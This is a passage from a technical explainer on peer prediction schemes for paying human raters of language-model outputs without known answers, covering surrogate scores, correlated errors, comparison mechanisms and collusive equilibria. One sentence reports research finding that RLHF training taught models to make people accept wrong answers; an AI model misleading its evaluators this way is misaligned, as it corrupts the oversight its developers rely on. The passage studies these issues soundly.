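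The method also works with more than two labels. The payer arranges the peer's error rates in a matrix, with a row for each true answer and a column for each label, and multiplies the list of ordinary scores by the inverse of this matrix. Suppose there are three labels, and the peer is right half the time and gives each wrong label a quarter of the time. The rater then earns three times the ordinary score for the peer's label, minus the scores for the other two. But with c labels the payer must estimate c² − 1 numbers, which is 8 for three labels and 24 for five, and must also know the order of the true answers from most to least common. Liu and colleagues warn that this version needs far more data than the two-label one.

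### Tests on human forecasts

Liu and colleagues calculated surrogate scores for 14 datasets of predictions on questions with known answers. Four came from the Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, three from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, and seven from MIT experiments on topics such as state capitals and the prices of artworks. Each dataset had 44 to 203 yes-or-no questions and 20 to 3,086 participants.

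They compared each person's surrogate score with the true score under three rules: the quadratic rule, the logarithmic rule, and one that rewards ranking events that happened above events that did not. The correlation exceeded 0.8 in 9 of the 14 datasets under all three rules. The peer truth serum, correlated agreement and the determinant mechanism did less well, though their designers had not meant them to reproduce the true scores. Among the 10% of forecasters with the best surrogate scores, 40% were also in the top 10% by the true quadratic score.

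When Liu and colleagues kept only four or five predictions per question, closer to what a company might collect, all the correlations fell. The surrogate scores still had a correlation above 0.5 with the true scores in more than half of the datasets. Under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, a simpler method had correlations above 0.8 in more datasets than the surrogate scores did. It scores each forecast against an average of everyone's predictions, pushed towards 0 or 1.

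The surrogate scores were biased in practice. Regressing them on the true scores gave slopes of 0.74, 0.73 and 0.84 for the three rules, where a slope of 1 would mean no bias. The scores in these tests measured losses, so the method made forecasters look about 20% more accurate than they were. Liu and colleagues suggest multiplying the scores by 1.25, which would not affect incentives, but a payer without the answers could not calculate the right multiplier for its own raters.

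These tests show how well the scores measure accuracy, but not whether people paid by surrogate scores would report honestly, because the participants weren't paid that way. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes using the method on forecasts of whether scientific claims would replicate, in part to give better forecasters more weight. Its authors say that without the true outcomes, they cannot claim much about whether they found the real experts.

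### When raters make the same mistakes

The correction assumes that raters' signals are independent given the truth. Suppose instead that a rater's signal raises the peer's chance of flagging a harmful output by δ₁ and a harmless one by δ₀. Either number can be negative. A rater with belief p then expects the peer to flag the output with probability

r = p(1 − e₁ + δ₁) + (1 − p)(e₀ + δ₀).

Putting this into the corrected score gives an expected payment of p′ · S(q, 1) + (1 − p′) · S(q, 0), where

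p′ = (r − e₀) / (1 − e₁ − e₀) = p + [pδ₁ + (1 − p)δ₀] / (1 − e₁ − e₀).

The rater therefore does best by reporting p′ instead of p, and the expected score for any report q is off by (p′ − p) · [S(q, 1) − S(q, 0)]. A given dependence distorts the score more when the denominator is smaller.

The chemist who recognises a toxic recipe has p = 1, but she expects only 20% of peers to notice the danger, instead of the usual 60%. For her, δ₁ = −0.4 and p′ = 0.2. She would earn 0.20 units on average by reporting that the output is certainly harmful, and 0.84 by reporting a 20% chance that it is.

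Shared mistakes usually have the opposite effect. Suppose that, besides the 20% of outputs that are harmful, another 20% are harmless but contain alarming words. Raters flag 40% of these and none of the other harmless outputs, so they still flag 10% of harmless outputs overall. But when a rater flags a harmless output, the peer now has a 40% chance of flagging it too, so δ₀ = 0.3. After a flag, p is still 0.6 but p′ is 0.84, so raters gain by exaggerating. Even if they stay honest, their average score rises from 0.88 to 0.93. Shared mistakes may be one reason the surrogate scores in the forecasting tests were too favourable.

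That calculation assumed the payer knew the correct error rates. If the payer instead estimates them from agreement between raters, it gets α = 0.20, β = 0.104 and γ = 0.056. It then concludes that 36% of outputs are harmful, and that raters catch 54% of these and falsely flag 1% of the rest. In effect, it has counted most of the alarming but harmless outputs as harmful. A rater with a belief of 0.6 would then do best to report 0.96.

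With three raters per output, the payer couldn't detect the mistake from the data, because a model with three equations and three unknowns fits perfectly. With four raters, the payer's model predicts that all four will flag the same output in 30.2 cases per 1,000. The true figure is 31.0, and detecting that difference would take many thousands of outputs.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests without knowing who is ill. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, two of which made correlated errors on ill patients. Assuming independence overstated the share of ill patients that the correlated tests detected by a median of 9.4 percentage points. Standard checks identified the correlated pair only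 10% to 12% of the time, and wrongly identified the other two tests in 50% to 65% of cases. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) found that modelling the dependence helped substantially when they knew which tests were correlated. When they didn't, their method worked reasonably well if the dependence affected only ill patients, but often failed to converge for more complex patterns.

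If nothing is known about the dependence, agreement provides no information about the truth. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves this for language models that label text, and the argument also applies to people. Any set of reports could have come from raters whose answers are unrelated to harm, so the share of harmful outputs could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Outside evidence about accuracy narrows the range. If a company knew that its raters catch at least half of harmful outputs and clear at least 85% of harmless ones, a flag rate of 20% would mean that between 6% and 40% of outputs are harmful.

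Independence is plausible when raters' errors come from inattention but not when they come from what a text says, according to *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025). *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) notes that raters with similar training may also respond alike. Replacing human peers with AI judges may not help. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine models were so correlated that the panel provided little more information than two independent judges would.

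### When error rates change

Liu and colleagues also assume that a rater's error rates are the same for every output. If they vary, raters' mistakes become correlated even when raters err independently on any given output. Suppose half of the harmful outputs are blatant and half are subtle, and raters flag 90% of the blatant ones and 30% of the subtle ones, for an average of 60%. A rater who flags a harmful output has probably seen a blatant one, so the chance that the peer flags it too rises to 75%. If the payer uses the average error rates, a rater who flags an output and believes it is harmful with probability 0.6 does best to report 0.78.

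*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, reports that pairs of annotators agreed on 56% to 69% of items about contested topics such as border control, and on 91% to 95% of items about clear-cut ones. Some of these figures are based on only 10 to 20 items, so they are imprecise. Individual annotators were also stricter on some topics than on others. A payer can estimate error rates separately for each topic, but then has less data for each estimate.

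Error rates can also change when the company updates its model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on human approval made people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers in question answering and programming. Error rates estimated on an old model's outputs may therefore be too low for the new one. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise reports that an AI judge's error rates cannot in general be carried over from one AI agent to another.

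The method doesn't strictly need a checkable fact. Liu and colleagues give the example of whether an essay is well written, where a single underlying quality could account for all the agreement between raters. If raters divide by politics or taste instead, the equations still produce two groups of outputs and a set of "error rates", but a rater's error may be only a difference of opinion.

### The price in noise

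For a fixed report q, the variance of the corrected score is

P(1 − P) · [S(q, 1) − S(q, 0)]² / (1 − e₁ − e₀)²,

where P is the probability that the peer flags the output. As e₁ + e₀ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the variance grows without limit.

In the running example, an honest rater's payment per output has a standard deviation of 0.52, compared with 0.23 if the payer could see the truth. The payer therefore needs about five times as many outputs to measure a rater's accuracy equally well, even if it knows the error rates exactly. Suppose worse peers caught only 30% of harmful outputs and flagged 20% of harmless ones. A skilled rater who correctly reported a 10% chance of harm would still earn 0.91 units on average, but would earn 2.59 if the peer did not flag the output and lose 5.41 if the peer did.

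## Paying for comparisons and rankings of model outputs

The schemes so far pay raters to judge one output at a time. In the first step of RLHF, however, raters usually compare several outputs, and payers cannot score these comparisons in quite the same way as labels.

Often only one person makes a given comparison. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, users vote on two models' answers in a single interaction (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025), so there may be no second vote on the same pair of answers. Comparisons also depend on each other. If output A beat B and B beat C, A will probably beat C. The multi-task schemes assume that tasks are independent and look alike in advance, and Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) conclude in *Carrot and Stick* that these schemes don't apply to comparisons.

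However, always giving the same answer is less tempting for comparisons than always answering "not harmful" was for labels. If the payer shuffles the display order, the first response is better only half the time. Raters may still slightly favour one position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators favoured the second response by a margin of 5.1%, though stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

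### The bonus-penalty mechanism

Chen, Feng and Yu score a comparison of A and B with the help of a third output, C.

1. One rater compares A with B.
2. A second rater compares C with B, and a third compares C with A.
3. If the first rater says that A is better, they earn 1 unit if C beat B and lose 1 unit if C beat A.
4. If the first rater says that B is better, they earn 1 unit if B beat C and lose 1 unit if A beat C.

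A rater who prefers output A to output B has evidence that A is good and B is poor, so a third output C should be more likely to beat B than to beat A. The rater never has to see C, and no two raters compare the same pair.

If three raters each compare a different pair of the outputs A, B and C, the payer can score each rater against the other two. When their answers fit a single ranking, the rater who compared the best output with the worst earns 1 unit and the others earn nothing. When the answers form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, each rater loses 1 unit. The payments reward raters for being consistent with each other. Raters who toss coins produce a cycle a quarter of the time and earn zero on average.

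A company that starts with an arbitrary list of pairs may need extra comparisons to complete these triangles. With Chen, Feng and Yu's method of adding them, the list grows to at most six times its original length.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

The mechanism relies on *strong stochastic transitivity*. If raters prefer X to Y more than half the time, and Y to Z more than half the time, then they must prefer X to Z more often than they prefer X to Y or Y to Z.

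The Bradley-Terry model, which gives each output a score and derives the odds of one beating another from the difference in scores, always satisfies this condition. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies typically train reward models on the Bradley-Terry assumption. A company that does so already assumes more about its raters than the mechanism requires.

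To see why honesty pays, let D be the chance that C beats B minus the chance that C beats A. If the peers are honest, a rater earns D on average by saying "A" and −D by saying "B". Suppose most raters prefer A to B. Then D is positive wherever C stands:

- If C is between A and B, it beats B more than half the time and A less than half the time.
- If C is better than both, strong stochastic transitivity implies that it beats B more often than it beats A.
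- If C is worse than both, A beats C more often than B does, so C again does better against B.

If most raters prefer B, D is negative for the same reasons.

The rater doesn't know what most others prefer, but their own preference is evidence. Let p be the share of raters who prefer A. Chen, Feng and Yu assume that the outputs look alike in advance, so p averages ½ and D averages 0 over the outputs that a rater might see. They also assume that raters are interchangeable and judge independently given the outputs. A rater who prefers A then expects to earn

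E[p · D] / E[p] = 2 · E[(p − ½) · D]

by saying so. The two factors in the last expression always have the same sign, so the expected payment is positive. Saying "B" would earn the same amount with a minus sign. Honesty is therefore a strict equilibrium.

For example, suppose one of the three outputs is good, one is middling and one is poor, and raters don't know which is which. They prefer good to middling 70% of the time, middling to poor 70%, and good to poor 90%.

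| True order, best first | Chance of preferring A to B | C beats B | C beats A | Average pay for "A" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 70% | 30% | 10% | +0.2 |
| A, C, B | 90% | 70% | 30% | +0.4 |
| C, A, B | 70% | 90% | 70% | +0.2 |
| B, A, C | 30% | 10% | 30% | −0.2 |
| B, C, A | 10% | 30% | 70% | −0.4 |
| C, B, A | 30% | 70% | 90% | −0.2 |

The six orders are equally likely at first, but a rater who prefers A to B should give more weight to the three that rank A above B. This rater expects C to beat B with probability 58% and to beat A with probability 42%. On average, the rater earns 0.16 units by answering honestly and loses 0.16 by answering falsely.

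Ordinary transitivity, in which the better output wins more than half the time, is not enough. In an example from the paper, raters choose correctly between neighbouring outputs 90% of the time but prefer the good output to the poor one only 60% of the time. An honest answer then loses about 0.11 units on average, even though the majority's preferences form no cycle. Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter condition than this example needs. If raters still choose correctly between neighbours 90% of the time, an honest answer gains on average as long as they prefer good to poor more than 70% of the time.

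Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry scores predict. They explain that near-copies differ in only a few details, so people compare them on those alone. Suppose a new version of an answer beats the old one 60% of the time, but beats an unrelated answer only 54% of the time, while the old version beats that unrelated answer 52% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the new version to beat the unrelated answer at least 60% of the time. If raters couldn't tell in advance which outputs were related, honesty would still pay, but only about 0.004 units per comparison.

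Coordination is less of a threat than under simple agreement pay. If every rater always chooses the first answer displayed, the bonus and the penalty cancel on average. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that when all raters use the same strategy, no equilibrium pays more than honesty, and only the one in which everybody reverses their answers pays as much. Raters with different strategies might earn more, but only with complex coordination.

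### Tests on sushi and music data

Chen, Feng and Yu calculated what the people in two existing datasets would have earned, treating their recorded answers as honest. Each bonus or penalty was 2 units.

In the first dataset, people ranked ten kinds of sushi. The main test used 249 women aged 30 to 49 with similar regional backgrounds, and averaged each woman's payment over 100 random choices of items and peers. Their mean payment was 0.137 units, and about 76% of them had a positive average, compared with about half when random answers replaced everyone's rankings. Among all 5,000 people in the dataset, the mean payment was 0.138 units, and 78.5% had a positive average.

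Majority preferences in the main group were transitive for every set of three items, but only 69% of the sets satisfied strong transitivity. The recorded answers earned more than random ones even though strong transitivity often failed. The test didn't measure whether people could have earned more by guessing what the majority liked.

The second dataset tested the same payment formula on friendships, using the connections and favourite artists of 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm. Each user reported whether they listened to a given artist. They earned a bonus for matching a friend and paid a penalty for matching someone who was not a friend. For Lady Gaga, the average payment was 0.37 units, and 76% of users earned a positive amount. For the Beatles, the figures were 0.137 units and 68.5%. The method worked less well for less popular artists.

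### Paying for agreement between rankings

When several raters see the same outputs, the payer can use a simpler method. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) have each rater rank the outputs, then compare the ranking with a peer's. The rater earns 1 unit for each pair of outputs that both rankings put in the same order and loses 1 unit for each pair in opposite orders. The number of pairs in opposite orders is the *Kendall tau distance* between the rankings. Four outputs make six pairs, so if two rankings differ only in the order of the top two outputs, the score is 5 − 1 = 4. The payer adds up a rater's scores against all peers.

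This is the same agreement pay that led raters to hide their flags, because a rater who had a flag to report could expect only a 40% chance that a peer would also flag the output. With comparisons, if raters have no reason to favour either output before evaluating them, the chance that a peer prefers A to B starts at 50%, so any evidence in favour of A raises it above 50%. In the example of good, middling and poor outputs, a rater who prefers A can expect 66% of peers to agree.

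This argument requires a rater's impressions of the outputs to be evidence for the order they suggest. The formal condition is *stochastic order consistency*. Suppose we swap a rater's impressions of two outputs and leave the rest unchanged. Whatever the other impressions are, the version that puts these two outputs in their true order must be more likely.

Let x be the rater's impressions and y the peer's, both with A above B, and let x′ and y′ be the same impressions with A and B swapped. Given x, the probability of y minus the probability of y′ is proportional to the average, over all possible true qualities θ, of

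[P(x | θ) − P(x′ | θ)] · [P(y | θ) − P(y′ | θ)].

Both brackets are positive if A is truly better and negative if B is truly better. Their product is positive either way, so the peer is more likely to agree with the rater about A and B than to disagree.

Several standard models satisfy the condition, including the Thurstone model, in which a rater's impression is the true quality plus a normally distributed error. Raters may differ in accuracy, but the condition can fail if they sometimes make enormous errors. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the distribution of errors still satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. They also prove that whenever the condition fails, there is some situation in which no fixed payment rule from a broad class makes honesty an equilibrium.

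The guarantee holds even though raters know more than a ranking conveys. Unlike yes-or-no labels, a ranking has no threshold that could drift. A rater who finds A only slightly better still expects slightly more than half of peers to agree. But the incentive is weak for close pairs. In a Thurstone model where qualities and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a rater whose impression of A is 2 higher than that of B expects 72% of peers to agree, while a rater whose impression is 0.1 higher expects 51%.

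Raters can also sort outputs into tiers, such as good, borderline and poor, if the payer fixes how many outputs go into each tier. When raters rank different subsets, the payer scores each rater against one randomly chosen peer, using only the pairs of outputs that both ranked. A pair can therefore affect payment only if at least two raters rank it. The bonus-penalty mechanism does not require this overlap.

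### Better odds of reaching any score

Most earlier guarantees concern a rater's average payment. But a rater may care more about reaching a minimum score, for instance if the company rehires only those who do. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, therefore defined a stronger property: for every possible score, honesty gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other strategy. They observed that no existing peer prediction mechanism naturally had this property without strong assumptions.

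Chen and colleagues prove that, under their mechanism, an honest ranking gives a rater the best chance of reaching any given score, provided the peers are honest. Any false ranking can be made honest by repeatedly swapping two neighbouring outputs that are in the wrong order according to the rater's own impressions. Each swap changes only one comparison, so the score against a peer rises by 2 if the peer agrees with the correction and falls by 2 if not. A majority of peers is more likely to agree than to disagree, so each swap improves the chance of reaching any given score.

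The table shows one rater's chances against one peer for three outputs. It uses the Mallows model, in which every ranking is possible but is less likely the more pairs it reverses from the true order. Here, each reversed pair halves the probability.

| Report | Score of 3 | At least 1 | At least −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ranking | 24% | 62% | 89% | 0.50 |
| Top two swapped | 19% | 56% | 86% | 0.24 |
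| Reversed ranking | 11% | 38% | 76% | −0.50 |

If everyone reports the same fixed ranking, such as the order in which the outputs are numbered, each rater scores 3 every time. To prevent raters from coordinating on the numbering, which the payer must do, Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling the outputs separately for each rater and rephrasing them. Each rater's strategy then has to depend on their opinion of the outputs, regardless of how they are numbered. Among such strategies, honesty earns the most on average, and the only other strategy that earns as much is for everyone to reverse their ranking. As with the determinant mechanism, shuffling doesn't stop raters from coordinating on something visible in the outputs, such as length.

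In simulations with 25 raters and 30 items, honest reports gave raters a better chance of reaching any given score than random reports did, as the theory predicts. Chen and colleagues also measured how much a rater's average score fell as their impressions became noisier, relative to the random variation in scores. As the number of items grew, this ratio was higher for their mechanism than for any other they tested, so a payer using it would need fewer rankings to tell careful raters from careless ones.

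In groups of 25 people from the sushi dataset, the recorded rankings generally scored better than random, fixed or reversed ones, but not at every threshold. Average scores also fell as Chen and colleagues scrambled a person's ranking more. As in the earlier sushi test, the participants weren't paid through the mechanism, so the results don't show how people would respond to it.

### Cycles and divided groups

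Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every rater has a consistent ranking. In an example that Liu, Long and colleagues take from voting theory, a third of raters rank three outputs A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires more than two thirds to prefer A to C.

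Under the bonus-penalty mechanism, a rater who prefers A to B loses a third of a unit on average by saying "A" and would earn a third by saying "B", because C beats B only a third of the time but beats A two thirds of the time. Even raters who don't know which way the cycle runs would lose a ninth of a unit on average by being honest.

The cycle also violates stochastic order consistency, which requires a rater with the ranking A, B, C to think a peer is more likely to hold B, A, C than B, C, A. In the cycle, nobody holds B, A, C, and a third of raters hold B, C, A. Under the agreement mechanism, this rater expects a third of a unit from reporting either the honest ranking or B, C, A. If the rater's group shrinks to 30% and the other two grow to 35% each, the rater expects 0.2 units from the honest ranking and 0.4 from B, C, A.

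Such cycles can arise when different criteria decide different pairs. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed examples from existing ratings by letting honesty decide one comparison and helpfulness another. It is unclear how often raters' real preferences form such cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues simulated random divisions of raters among the six possible rankings of three outputs, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. They also proved that a cycle among some of the outputs becomes almost certain as the number of outputs grows, if raters' rankings are sufficiently random. The main sushi group had no cycles among ten items.

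When raters are divided, a false vote can earn more than an honest one even without a cycle. Suppose three answers differ only in formality, and 70% of raters always prefer the more formal answer while 30% prefer the more casual one. A rater who knows they are in the minority compares a casual answer with a formal one. If the third answer falls between them, it beats the formal answer 30% of the time and the casual one 70% of the time. An honest vote for the casual answer then loses 0.4 units on average, and a false vote earns 0.4. If the third answer is more formal or more casual than both, either vote earns zero on average. Under the agreement mechanism, the same rater would lose 1.2 units on average by ranking all three answers honestly and earn 1.2 by reversing the ranking.

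Here the bonus-penalty mechanism fails because raters are not interchangeable, and the agreement mechanism fails because they don't all tend to favour the same true order. Both failures depend on what raters know about each other. If raters had no idea whether most people preferred formal or casual answers, each would treat their own taste as evidence and expect 58% of peers to share it. Under both mechanisms, they would then expect to earn more by reporting honestly.

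## Why coordinated and superficial answers can pay more than honest ones

A rater with minority tastes can sometimes earn more by changing only their own answer. Raters who change their answers together have more ways to earn more, because a payer who sees only the reports can't always tell what they were based on.

### Everyone gives the same answer

Under Miller and colleagues' method with the quadratic rule, honest raters average 0.85 units in the running example. Raters who all say "not harmful" without reading anything earn 0.9775 each, because the method treats each label as a forecast of the peers' labels, which then match it.

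Kong and colleagues worked out every equilibrium of the method for two labels. There are always seven to nine, and the running example has seven.

| What every rater does | Average pay |
|---|---|
| Always says "not harmful" | 0.978 |
| Reports 69% of their flags and nothing else | 0.881 |
| Reports honestly | 0.850 |
| Hides every flag, but says "harmful" for 32% of the other outputs | 0.796 |
| Says "harmful" at random 27.5% of the time | 0.785 |
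| Reports every flag, and says "harmful" for 15% of the other outputs | 0.776 |
| Always says "harmful" | 0.640 |

Two dishonest equilibria pay more than honesty. The one in the second row is fragile because any drop in the share of flags that raters report shifts them to the equilibrium in the first row.

Raters who coordinate can earn more than honest ones even when they are also asked to predict other raters' answers. Under Witkowski and Parkes's robust Bayesian truth serum, honest raters average 1.68 units, while raters who all say "not harmful" and predict that nobody will say "harmful" earn 2, the highest possible payment.

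No scheme based only on reports can eliminate every uninformative equilibrium, because a rater earns nothing extra by examining an output if no peer's report depends on it. Designers have therefore tried to make these equilibria pay less than honesty, or to eliminate the most tempting ones.

*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) studies payments that resist collusion. One of its schemes pays for near-agreement instead of full agreement. The payer counts how many of three other raters said "harmful". In a version for the running example, a rater who says "not harmful" earns 1 unit if exactly one of the three said "harmful" and 0.1 if all three did. A rater who says "harmful" earns 2 units if exactly two of them did and 0.1 if none did. Honest raters average 0.31 units. If everyone says "not harmful", they all earn nothing, and any one of them could earn 0.1 by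 saying "harmful".

The payer needs four raters per output and must know the prior and the error rates. Even then, there is a nearly constant equilibrium in which raters ignore the outputs and say "harmful" at random about 3.5% of the time. It pays only 0.1 units, but raters can get stuck in it because saying "harmful" becomes more profitable if they say it slightly less often and less profitable if they say it more often. Shnayder and colleagues found that simulated populations of learning raters tended to settle close to constant answers under this scheme.

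Kong and colleagues use a fine instead. They first choose payments under which honesty earns more than any other equilibrium in which reports depend on the output. In the running example, one such scheme pays 1 unit when both raters say "harmful", 0.34 when both say "not harmful", and nothing when they differ. Honest raters then average 0.313 units, compared with 0.299 in the next best of these equilibria. Always saying "harmful" would still earn 1 unit, so the payer fines a rater whenever all the *other* raters of the output gave the same label. Raters can't affect their own fine, so it doesn't change which report is best for them.

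Honest raters also pay the fine when the others happen to agree, so there must be enough raters to make such agreement rare. Kong and colleagues' formula requires about 36 raters per output in the running example, and at most 30 in their own. Few companies would pay for so many judgements of one output, and the payer must also know the prior. The method doesn't work if raters flag exactly half of all outputs.

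*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) describes a *disagreement mechanism* that a payer can use without knowing the prior. It collects a label and a prediction from each of at least four raters. Individual raters earn more for agreeing with each other, but the group earns more when raters with different labels make different predictions. Raters who agree to always give the same answer lose this extra group pay. Honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy, except those that only swap the labels.

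Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme pays 0 units for constant answers and 0.08 for honest ones, and it needs neither predictions nor a known prior. Its drawback is the large random variation in individual payments.

### Everyone swaps the labels

Raters could all swap their labels, saying "harmful" when they think an output is harmless and "not harmful" when they think it is harmful. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no mechanism can always pay strictly more for honesty than for this swap unless it has outside information about the raters' prior.

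The proof compares two situations. In situation A, the running example, two raters both privately flag 8% of outputs, neither flags 68%, and only one flags the remaining 24%. In situation B, both flag 68%, neither flags 8%, and only one flags the remaining 24%. Honest raters in A send the same reports as swapping raters in B. Their beliefs about each other's reports also match, so asking for predictions would not reveal the difference. Any mechanism must therefore pay both groups the same on average. Likewise, swapping raters in A earn the same as honest raters in B.

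If honesty paid strictly more in both situations, then

honest in A > swapped in A = honest in B > swapped in B = honest in A,

which is impossible. The argument extends to any renaming of three or more labels.

A little outside information is enough to rule out the swap. If the payer knows that raters privately flag fewer than half of the outputs, the raters cannot be in situation B. In Miller and colleagues' method, the payer knows even more. Under that method, raters who swap in the running example would average only 0.65 units, and each would gain by abandoning the swap.

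Kong and Schoenebeck also consider such swaps unnatural and risky, since they require extreme coordination. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, a rater who swaps while everyone else is honest loses 0.08 units on average instead of gaining 0.08. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) adds that swapping takes as much effort as honesty, so raters would take a risk and still have to examine every output, for no extra pay. The payer would also lose no information, because anyone who discovered the swap could reverse it. Although the impossibility still holds, a labelling project is unlikely to fail because raters swap their answers.

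### Everyone judges something easier

A *shared cue* is a more serious danger. Suppose length is unrelated to harm, but all raters call an output "harmful" if it is longer than the median and "not harmful" if it is shorter. Two raters then always agree on the same output, and their labels for two different outputs match half the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme pays each of them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 units on average, over six times what honest raters earn. Following the cue is also an equilibrium, since a single rater who switched to honest answers would average 0.

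The table compares average payments when all raters follow the same strategy.

| Scheme | Honest | Always "not harmful" | By length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement pay | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |
| Miller and colleagues, quadratic rule | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Robust Bayesian truth serum | 1.68 | 2 | 2 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.08 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Determinant mechanism, four outputs | 0.0064 | 0 | 0.25 |

The schemes that best deter constant answers are the worst at deterring answers based on length. Miller and colleagues' method pays less for answers based on length than for honest ones because the payer set the payments for a batch in which raters flag 20% of outputs rather than 50%. But under that method, answers based on a cue that appears in only 5% of outputs would earn 0.96.

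More skilful raters would not close the gap, because Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme pays most for a label that divides the outputs evenly, and harm does not. When 20% of outputs are harmful, the scheme would pay raters who made no mistakes 0.32 units. Raters who guessed length at a glance and were wrong 30% of the time, independently of each other, would still earn 0.08, as much as honest raters earn for reading the outputs.

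Raters who compare outputs can also earn more by coordinating on a superficial feature than by answering honestly. If they always prefer the longer answer, their choices fit a single ranking, and Chen, Feng and Yu's bonus-penalty mechanism pays them a third of a unit on average. Honest raters earned 0.16 in the earlier example of good, middling and poor outputs.

These results don't contradict the theorems showing that honesty pays the most. In the standard model, as Aznag and colleagues set it out, each rater receives only one signal per output, "harmful" or "not harmful", so every dishonest strategy is a garbling of that signal. A rater who knows only that an output seems harmful can't work out its length, so a rater who answers by length is using a different signal rather than garbling this one.

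The signal could instead be everything a rater notices about an output. Length and harm are then both garblings of that signal, and the theorems show that reporting either one can't pay more than reporting the whole signal. But a rater who may only answer "harmful" or "not harmful" can't report the whole signal, and the theorems don't determine whether answering based on length or harm pays more.

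### The argument of Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) turns this gap into a general result. Its example is students grading each other's essays, where a glance reveals length, formatting and grammatical errors, but judging quality requires reading the essay. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar danger with language models, where raters without proper incentives may not bother to distinguish truthful answers from ones that merely sound authoritative. Raters could also use a verdict copied from an AI model as a shared cue.

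Gao and colleagues consider *universal* mechanisms, which a payer can run with any number of raters from three up and without knowing how the signals are distributed. Most of the schemes above are universal, but Miller and colleagues' method is not. Suppose raters can observe two kinds of signal, and would report either one honestly in equilibrium if it were the only one available. If one signal earns raters more under a universal mechanism, that signal could be the superficial one and the other the one the payer wants. Raters would then earn more by reporting the superficial signal, because the mechanism pays according to the reports alone. If the two signals earn the same, honesty still has no advantage. No universal mechanism can therefore guarantee that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium.

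The result is stronger if careful judgement takes effort. Suppose raters notice an authoritative tone in the same pattern as they notice harm, so that two raters both notice it in 8% of outputs and neither does in 68%. The payer then receives the same pattern of reports and pays the same 0.08 units, but raters who go by tone are all better off because they avoid the effort of careful reading. For every universal mechanism, there is such a case, in which raters gain more by reporting a superficial cue than by answering honestly.

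Each theorem proves only that such cases exist. Honesty can still be the best-paid equilibrium if careful judgements are correlated strongly enough to make up for the extra effort. But the payer can't learn from the reports whether the correlation is that strong, and the calculations above suggest that it is unlikely to be when harm is rare and hard to spot. The same researchers then study what a payer can achieve by checking some reports against trusted answers.

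### Removing the cue from the payment

A payer who knows which cue raters might use can avoid rewarding it. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, the payer could compare long outputs only with other long outputs, and short ones only with other short ones. Raters who go by length then always match on both the bonus task and the penalty tasks, so they earn nothing. Honest raters still earn 0.08 if length is unrelated to harm.

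*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) models a reviewer who makes little effort as seeing only part of what a careful reviewer sees. A commonly known synopsis, such as a paper's introduction, may completely determine that part. If it does, the payer could calculate the low-effort answer from the synopsis and reward only what a rater adds to it.

Raters can choose from endlessly many cues. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of grading an essay by its first word, and conclude that such behaviour seems impossible to rule out completely. Each yes-or-no cue the payer removes doubles the number of groups and leaves fewer outputs in each. If long answers really are harmful more often, removing length as a cue also reduces what honest raters earn.

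Kong and Schoenebeck suggest asking careful raters to predict the lazy answer, using their mechanisms for experts. Someone who has graded an essay properly can usually guess what grade a hurried reader would give it. The payer no longer has to list the cues in advance, but must rely on careful raters knowing how careless ones think.

### Can raters coordinate?

Honesty remains an equilibrium under Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, even though raters would earn more if they all judged by length. They would have to switch together, and the payer can make this harder by choosing each rater's peer at random and not revealing who it is.

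Suppose a share r of a large pool of raters agrees to go by length, and the rest stay honest. A member of this ring meets another member with probability r and earns 0.5r on average. An honest rater earns 0.08(1 − r). Joining the ring pays only if

0.5r > 0.08(1 − r), or r > 13.8%.

A few friends would therefore lose money by colluding, although they would earn 0.5 units each if the payer always paired them with each other. This protection weakens if examining an output takes effort. If that effort is worth 0.04 units to a rater, a ring of 7% of raters is large enough to profit. Under the determinant mechanism, 2.5% is enough even when reading takes no effort, because the gap between the two payments is much wider.

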